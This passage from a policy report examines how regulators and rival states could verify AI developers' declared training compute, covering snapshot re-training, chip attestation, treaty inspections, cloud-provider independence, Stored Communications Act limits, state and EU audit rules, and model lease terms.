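Cankaya and colleagues also argue that verified work that fully occupies a cluster leaves no time for other work. This approach suits a cluster that serves customers around the clock. A training cluster may communicate very little with the outside for weeks, so recorders on the links between its machines would be more useful, but Cankaya and colleagues leave the details of those recorders for later work. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

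### Saved snapshots and repeated training

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking the training itself. As Ansari summarises the scheme, software built into the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights during training and calculates a hash of it. The chips keep the hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors later collect the logs from a sample of chips.

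The developer must then explain the snapshots with a transcript of the run that lists the data and settings for each stage. The verifier picks a few stretches of training at random, loads the snapshot from the start of each, and repeats the training. If the result closely matches the next snapshot, that stretch probably happened as the developer described.

Checking the training transcript would test the declared token count, which invoices, inspections and power records cannot do. If the developer left the last 3.5 trillion tokens out of the transcript, the final snapshot would differ from the released model. If it left out a stretch in the middle, the recorded training would not produce the snapshot after the gap from the one before it. Secretly training a second model on the same chips would leave snapshots that do not match any declared run.

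Repeating a small part of the run is practical, since 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform one per cent of the example run, or 9×10^23 operations, in about 26 days. Developers will not want to lose control of their data and snapshots, so Shavit suggests using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which the verifier supplies and secures the chips and the developer's guards control everything that leaves the room.

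The weakness is that a dishonest developer might invent a transcript. Baker and colleagues note that the developer could create snapshots that pass the repeat test without doing the training between them, and that verifiers need further tests to catch this. Shavit left provably secure versions to future work. Ansari puts the whole approach in the "requires R&D" category, meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

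### Signed statements from the chips

A verifier would need less of its own equipment if it could trust data reported by the chips. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity or the software it is running. NVIDIA already fuses such a key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. In principle, a signed statement could also show that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations.

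Cloud customers already use attestation to protect their data from other people on the same machines. An owner that wants to deceive a verifier is much harder to defend against because it has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack them. Ansari therefore thinks existing attestation could support simpler checks in the near term, but a version able to resist a state still needs research. Ansari also reports that NVIDIA's secure mode did not yet cover several GPUs working together. NVIDIA had promised this for its next generation, so that limit may be out of date.

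Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on chips for security. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading manufacturers, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's security technology in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but others are permanent. Replacing the chips would cost the developer in the example $1.5 billion at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume.

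| Method | What it could establish | Maturity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic recording | That recorded inputs and outputs match the declared work | Design on paper, with some parts already in use | A small engineering team for months, then up to €22.5 million a year in storage for 100,000 GPUs |
| Snapshots and repeated training | That the declared steps produced the released model | Needs research, according to Ansari | A trusted cluster, for example 1,000 H100s for 26 days to repeat 1% of the example run |
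| Attestation | Which chips and software did the work, and perhaps how much | Commercial versions exist, but not ones that would reliably resist a state | Low if the existing chips are secure, $1.5 billion to replace the example cluster if they are not |

A domestic regulator could use early versions of these methods sooner than the table indicates, because it can also fine a developer for tampering. It could begin by ordering developers to keep snapshots and the matching data, which requires no new hardware. A developer might still falsify these records, but it would have to keep the false history consistent for months.

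### When the verifier is a rival state

A government checking another government's AI companies has no such power to punish. It also gains little if the developer leases from a provider in the developer's own country, because it would trust the provider's invoices no more than the developer's logs. A lease would help if the cluster were on the verifying government's own territory or in a third country it trusted, but few developers would train their best model in either place.

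A rival state therefore has to start with evidence that it can gather or test itself, whoever owns the chips. It can get satellite images without cooperation, but it needs cooperation to collect any evidence on the site. Both sides also have reason to fear the monitoring equipment, since a recorder could spy on or sabotage the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states agree on one simple, public design for each device. Each side would scan the devices before installation and take a random sample apart.

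#### A ban with inspectors on site

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The example run is 90 times this limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would have to show them its code and data and hand over snapshots on request.

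Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small unmonitored cluster could not break the ban quickly. California's law leaves open how to count operations, but the draft uses the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

#### Where the proposals disagree

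Scher and colleagues disagree with Baker and colleagues about how intrusive verification has to be. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access from the start. They don't believe remote attestation can replace it, partly because an owner whose chips are in an unknown place could decline to install the necessary update. Baker and colleagues think chips, attached devices and human sources could each eventually provide enough evidence on their own. The disagreement is partly about timing. Baker and colleagues accept that the technical options are not ready, and Scher and colleagues hope better chips will later reduce the number of inspections.

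The two proposals also cover very different scales. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to leave smaller users alone. Scher and colleagues cover clusters as small as 16 H100s because they expect better algorithms to make small clusters dangerous. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

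Koopmanschap and Barten's results count against that confidence. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, hundreds of times less than the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten largely accept that Scher and colleagues' rules would work inside a monitored facility, because inspectors who still had doubts could have its power cut. As the permitted cluster size falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Baker and colleagues put more weight on the unsolved security problems of monitoring known clusters.

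Koopmanschap and Barten's worry is less pressing for a run the size of the example, because a 50-megawatt site is hard to hide. It is harder to determine what the chips inside it did, and Baker and colleagues' caution on that point seems justified. Cutting the power can stop a forbidden run, but a rival state cannot learn from it whether a finished run took 9×10^25 operations or 10% more.

Until the technical methods improve, rival states would depend heavily on whistleblowers and staff interviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, which makes both easier to use. But a state could staff a secret project with a few people chosen for their loyalty.

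### Using the same tools at a leased site

Most of these methods depend on the building and the machines, so they work about as well when the developer rents. The main difference is whose permission the verifier needs:

| Method | Does it work as well at a leased site? | Whose consent the verifier needs there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and public permits | Yes | Nobody's |
| Electricity records | Yes, if the site has one tenant | The utility's or the provider's |
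| Chip sales records | Partly, because they name the provider and not the tenant | The seller's or the provider's |
| Inspections and serial-number checks | Yes | The provider's, and the developer's if the lease restricts visitors |
| Location checks | Yes | The provider's, and the developer's on bare metal |
| Traffic recording | Yes, if the verifier can separate the tenant's traffic | Both |
| Snapshots and repeated training | Yes | The developer's, and the provider's for any change to the chips' built-in software |
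| Attestation | Yes | The developer's for facts about its software, and the provider's if it controls the machines |

A regulator doesn't need consent if it has the legal power to enter a site or demand records. In colocation, where the developer owns the machines but not the building, the operator can let an inspector into the building, but only the developer can open the racks.

A provider's cooperation is most useful for counting chips. The provider owns the chips, has its own inventory and knows which racks each customer uses, so an inspector could compare its records with the developer's and with the machines on the floor. At a self-built site, the inspector would have the developer's inventory and perhaps the chip seller's invoice.

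A developer that owns its cluster can agree on its own to methods that examine the work itself, while a lease means the provider must be persuaded too. The provider could attach a traffic recorder to its own network, but the developer would have to store the original data and help repeat the work. Under a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, the provider would also have trouble justifying the recorder to its customer.

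## Whether the provider is independent and free to disclose

Even a provider with excellent records might not share them. It may want to protect a customer that it partly owns or that supplies most of its income, or a contract or law may forbid disclosure.

### Financial ties

Several companies that supply computing to OpenAI and Anthropic also hold shares in them. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025 that, according to court filings, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. Later fundraising has probably changed these percentages.

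CoreWeave is tied to its customers mainly because it depends on them for revenue. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus. CoreWeave also agreed to issue $350 million of its shares to OpenAI around the time of their first contract. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips, owns some of its shares, and in September 2025 agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That guarantee should make CoreWeave less afraid of losing a customer.

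Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that American and British competition authorities were already looking into partnerships of this kind. Those authorities are concerned with market power, while a verifier worries about whether a provider would give evidence against a business it partly owns.

How much a provider's financial ties matter probably depends on the type of record. A provider issues its invoices long before anyone disputes a declaration, and its financial auditors check the accounts that include them. To understate the chip-hours in the running example, it would also have to falsify its revenue. Financial ties are a greater risk where the provider has to use its judgement. It could assume a low utilisation rate, set a classifier to raise few alarms, or accept a weak explanation for 47 spare days, and nobody could easily prove bad faith.

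### Google and the affiliate test

Google is the hardest case because it is a developer, a cloud provider and an investor in a rival. When it trains a Gemini model, its data centre staff may keep careful records, but they work for the same company as the model's developers. When Anthropic trains on Google's chips, Google is a separate party, but it gains as a shareholder and supplier if Anthropic does well and as a competitor if Anthropic runs into trouble with a regulator. Anthropic also has good reason to limit what a competitor can see of its work.

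Heim and colleagues propose that companies that supply computing power to themselves should have the same duties as those that lease it to customers. A regulator could then punish Google for falsifying its records of a Gemini run, but Google would still be confirming its own declaration.

A developer could also try to create a second party on paper. Suppose the developer in the example sells its 50,000 chips to a subsidiary and leases them back for 100 days, and the subsidiary invoices it for 120 million chip-hours. The lease is real, but the parent can replace the subsidiary's managers at any time, so the people who write the declaration also control the invoice. The invoice is not independent evidence, because the subsidiary's staff could not contradict the parent without its permission.

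The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a usable definition for this test. It defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A regulator could treat any cluster leased from an affiliate as self-built. The definition would not cover a minority investor, but a separate rule in the Act bars large AI developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other. That rule does not apply to cloud providers, and the table shows what would happen if it did.

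| Provider and developer | Under common control? | Financial interest, apart from payment for services? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidiary leasing chips to its parent | Yes | Yes |
| Google's data centres and Gemini | Yes, the same company | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Probably not | Yes, Microsoft holds shares |
| Amazon or Google and Anthropic | Probably not | Yes, both hold shares |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | No | Yes, if OpenAI still holds its shares |
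| CoreWeave and Meta | No | None in the published contract |

Most of the large leases would fail an independence test that Illinois considers reasonable for an auditor. The providers' records can still be useful, just as a bank can produce honest statements for a company whose shares it owns. But a verifier should take only the raw records from such a provider and have someone other than the provider draw the conclusions.

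### Banks, airlines and auditors

Governments already rely on private companies to check their own customers. Heim and colleagues point to banks, and to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. An airline loses one fare when it turns a passenger away, but a compute provider that reports its largest customer could put more than half its revenue at risk. The provider is therefore more like an accounting firm whose audit client chooses and pays it.

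American banks filed far more reports after the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985, which suggests that legal duties have little effect until somebody enforces them. The increase does not show that the reports were accurate.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied,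 and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a finished training run. Still, the false readings clustered just under a threshold, which is where a false compute declaration would be most tempting. For compute, the natural equivalent would be for the regulator to choose the auditor, pay it from fees on developers, and have someone else repeat part of the calculation.

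Criminal liability does not reliably stop a company's own staff from helping to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The charges show that such schemes can be discovered, but nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

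Liability can also give a company a reason to avoid information. Under US export law, a chip seller is generally responsible for what a reseller does only if it has "knowledge" of the diversion, so BIS warns exporters that they cannot "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. If a law punished compute providers only for concealing what they knew, a bare-metal provider could comply by measuring as little as possible, so the law would also have to specify which records the provider must create.

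Personal liability might make a provider's managers take compliance more seriously than a fine on the company would. The Commerce Department's proposed cloud rule of 2024 would have required providers to designate a responsible senior manager. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* objected that individual employees might then be liable for failures to comply. For a verifier, that liability is an advantage, though it could also lead managers to report every doubtful case to protect themselves.

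### Confidentiality clauses and the Stored Communications Act

A provider that wants to help may be barred by contract from disclosing information. CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI, for example, prevent it from voluntarily sharing even the order forms, though they do not override a valid legal demand.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts voluntary disclosure, whatever the contract allows. Congress passed it to protect the privacy of people who store or process data on other companies' computers. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a company that provides "remote computing service" to the public may not knowingly give a governmental entity a record about a customer. Exceptions include customer consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The ban on disclosing customer records does not cover disclosure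 to private parties, so a provider can report a customer's chip-hours to a private auditor if its contract permits.

The Stored Communications Act became an issue when the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who might be training large models capable of malicious cyber activity. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, explain that a provider would have had 15 days to send the Department the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment, along with information about the training run. A verifier of training compute would want similar information.

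Salgado and Litt, who formerly held senior legal and security posts at Google and in American intelligence, argue that the reporting duty conflicts with the Act. A remote computing service is one that offers the public "computer storage or processing services", which describes most cloud companies. A regulation cannot override a statute. The emergency powers behind the rule come from an older and more general law, so in their view those powers do not override the Act either. They acknowledge that the Department may have had an answer, but the Department did not mention the problem in its proposal.

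The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights non-profit, reached the same conclusion in its comments to the Department. It said the Act does not stop the government from requiring a provider to keep records, but the government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to collect them, unless an exception applies. It asked the Department to drop the reporting duty or limit it to companies the Act does not cover.

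It also objected to the record-keeping on privacy grounds. Providers would have had to keep foreign customers' payment details and the times and network addresses of their logins for two years after an account closed. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that these files would attract hackers. A verifier of training compute needs few of these personal details, so a narrower law could avoid much of this objection.

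#### What each legal route would reach

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out what the government can demand from a provider. In the running example, a regulator that wanted CoreWeave's records of 50,000 H100s would have these options:

| Route | What the regulator could get | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subpoena authorised by statute, or a grand jury or trial subpoena | Customer's name and address, start date, length and type of service, session times, source of payment | The list does not clearly include the number of chips, and omits power and traffic readings |
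| Court order | Other customer records as well | The records must be relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Search warrant | Other customer records as well | A judge must find probable cause of a crime |
| Customer's consent | Whatever the consent covers | The customer can refuse unless a law or contract obliges it to agree |
| New federal statute | Whatever Congress specifies | Congress has not passed one |

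A subpoena would therefore probably establish the 100 days, but perhaps not the 50,000 chips. A regulator could argue that the type of service includes cluster size, and a court might agree, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

The limits on court orders are a particular problem for state AI laws. Illinois enforces its Act through civil penalties, so an understated compute figure would not by itself lead to a criminal investigation. A state legislature can authorise its own agency to issue subpoenas, but it cannot add to the federal list of what a subpoena can obtain. It probably also could not require providers to report regularly to the state, because that would conflict with the federal ban.

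The easiest way for a regulator to get around these limits is to go to the developer. The Act restricts what the provider may disclose about a developer, but it does not protect the developer from an order to produce its own invoices or to authorise the provider to release the records. The developer might alter an invoice before handing it over, so a regulator would do better to demand the authorisation and collect the records from the provider.

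Congress could also settle the conflict by adding an exception to the Act for chip-hours and customer identities above a high threshold. The Act already expressly permits cloud companies to disclose customer records in connection with their mandatory reports of child sexual abuse material. A new exception would also give providers some protection, because customers cannot sue them for disclosures that follow a subpoena, court order or statutory authorisation.

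In the meantime, the government can request that a provider preserve its existing records. The provider must then keep them for 90 days while the government seeks a subpoena or order, and for another 90 days if the government renews the request. The request must arrive before the provider deletes the records, and a provider that never measured the cluster's power would have no power records to preserve.

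A developer that runs its own cluster does not provide a service to the public, and arguably neither does a financing vehicle with one tenant, so the Act may not apply to either. In that case, the Act would not prevent routine reports about a self-built cluster, although it could block the same reports about a leased one.

#### The providers' objections

CCIA (2024) and other trade associations raised a more practical objection to the 2024 rule, telling the Commerce Department that cloud providers do not readily have the information about AI models that it called for. They asked the Department to separate AI reporting from the customer identity checks and allow more time for it. The objection is fair for a model's capabilities or token count, but much weaker for chip-hours, which providers need to bill their customers.

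The i2Coalition, another association of infrastructure companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This would spare providers from investigating their customers' work. But if a provider passes on a customer's statement without comparing it with its own records, the regulator receives the same declaration twice.

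### An auditor with a right of access

An auditor avoids several of these problems because it does not have to own or operate the chips. It can examine invoices and meter readings at a leased site, and job logs, purchase records and electricity bills at a self-built one. It can also compare the total with the developer's other clusters. The value of an audit depends on who appoints the auditor and whether the auditor can get records from companies other than the developer. Legislators and developers have recently proposed or adopted several forms of outside scrutiny, none designed mainly to check compute.

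#### Illinois

Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under an Act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), neither California nor New York requires this. The Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies the audit duty to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

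The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks and publishing reports about its models. One of those rules requires a transparency report for every new frontier model, and an auditor can hardly tell whether the developer has complied without knowing which models passed 10^26 operations. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. Those materials could therefore include training logs and cloud invoices, although the Act does not mention compute records.

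This helps only if the developer is already subject to the audit. Suppose the model in the running example is the developer's largest. If the developer falsely claims 9×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, it also claims that it has no frontier model and needs no auditor, and so avoids the audit that might have exposed the false figure. If the developer had already trained another model above the threshold, the auditor would be in place and could question the new model's figure.

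The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although it cannot make payment depend on the result. This is closer to the ordinary audit arrangement in Gujarat than to the one that worked there. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, so the state could use the same channel to pay auditors itself.

An auditor may also find the compute records awkward to use, because the developer can require it to work on the premises and forbid it to copy or remove material. The auditor would then have to bring the provider's invoices, which the Act gives it no power to demand from the provider. The penalties also fall on the developer. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit duty covers, and at $3 million for later ones.

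From January 2027, the Act also requires a privately held developer to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, which would help a verifier spot providers with a stake in the developer. The Act protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who maintains the job scheduler, and it does not cover a cloud provider's staff.

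#### California

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an organisation's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses and that company's affiliates. A subsidiary that leased chips to its parent would have trouble meeting this standard.

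A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will have to register before conducting audits the law covers, and they may not audit a company if a financial or business relationship would impair their objectivity. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit, whereas an earlier version barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

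These laws could create a supply of qualified auditors, but SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one. It also does not give auditors a right to obtain compute records from a developer or a cloud company. California would need to add an audit duty and access rights before the register could help much with verification.

#### The European Commission

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the compute records that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

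Article 91 allows the Commission to question the "provider" of a model, which in the Act means the company that develops it or places it on the market, not the company that rents out the chips. The Commission can order a developer to produce its invoices from CoreWeave, but it cannot use this power to demand CoreWeave's own copies. A developer must answer for its records whether it owns or leases its chips.

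#### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. Under the accord, the companies police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company could refuse to give an auditor its compute records without breaking any law. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave did not sign, although they hold many of the outside records of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing.

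Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately committed the company in an essay that month to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside the company could watch a run as it happened and read the scheduler's log before anyone had a reason to edit it. This would work equally well on owned and leased chips. But evaluators don't need billing records or access to the scheduler to test a model for dangerous behaviour, so the developers would have to grant that access explicitly.

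| Measure | Does it cover compute records? | Does it bind the developer? | Does it bind a separate cloud provider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois audits | Not by name, but an auditor may need them | Yes, from 2028, if it is large enough | No |
| California's laws on auditors | No access right in SB 813 | SB 813 imposes no duty to be audited | No |
| EU information requests | Yes | Yes | Not under Article 91 |
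| White House accord | No specific commitment reported | Only as a voluntary promise | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No specific commitment reported | Only as a voluntary promise | No |

A government can use export law to require data centre operators to keep records. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS requires data centres with "validated end user" status, which lets them receive chips under a general authorisation, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require such logs. A law on training compute could impose a similar duty on the operator of every large cluster, whether that is the developer or a cloud company.

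### Contract terms that would let a provider confirm a declaration

Until a law binds providers directly, a regulator could bind them indirectly by requiring developers to include certain terms in their leases. The terms below cover the record-keeping needed for compute accounting and the consent to disclosure needed under the Stored Communications Act. "Customer" means the developer, and the regulator would choose the Auditor.

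1. The Provider shall record, for each day of the lease, the type, number and serial numbers of the chips available to the Customer and the hours they were out of service. It shall also record hourly readings of the power the machines drew and the volume of data they exchanged, but not the content of that data.
2. The Provider shall keep these records for as long as the Customer deploys a model trained on the chips, and for five years afterwards.
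3. If the chips could have performed more than 10^26 operations during the lease, the Customer shall give the Provider and the Auditor a statement within 30 days of finishing each large training run. The statement shall give the dates, the number of chips and the operations that the Customer attributes to them.
4. Within another 30 days, the Provider shall send the Auditor its own figures for chip-hours and maximum operations, and identify any conflict between its records and the Customer's statement. A named officer shall sign the reply. The Customer may comment on it but may not edit or delay it.
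5. The Customer consents to the release of these records to the Auditor and to the authorities named in the lease, and shall not withdraw that consent while the Provider has to keep the records.
6. The Customer shall tell the Auditor about every affiliate or outside party whose work runs on the chips, and every other cluster that contributed to the same model.
7. The Customer shall not end the lease, withhold payment or reduce an order because of a reply that the Provider gave in good faith. The Provider shall pay an agreed penalty for a reply it knew to be false.
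8. The Auditor shall have no financial interest in the Customer or the Provider.

The third term applies to large leases even when the developer makes no public declaration, because a developer below the American threshold may never publish a figure. The fifth would also protect the provider from a claim that it breached confidentiality. If a statute required the developer to consent, a court might question whether that consent was valid. Even without valid consent, the Stored Communications Act allows the provider to send its reply to the private auditor, and the auditor could report to the regulator.

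A large customer would have little reason to accept these terms voluntarily, and a provider that was the only one to propose them might lose the contract to a competitor. A law that required them in every lease above a certain size would remove that disadvantage, but developers might then buy their own chips instead of leasing them. To prevent this, the law would have to give the auditor similar access to self-built clusters, with signed figures from the chip seller and the electricity supplier in place of the provider's reply.

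In the running example, the provider would reply that it supplied 50,000 H100s for 120 million chip-hours, enough for at most 4.3×10^26 operations at 16 bits. It could add that the declared 9×10^25 implies an average utilisation of 21%, and say whether its power readings show the chips working throughout. The reply would expose a false claim that the developer used 30,000 chips or stopped after 60 days. But if the true total was 1.005×10^26, the provider could still honestly sign a statement that its records did not contradict the declared figure.
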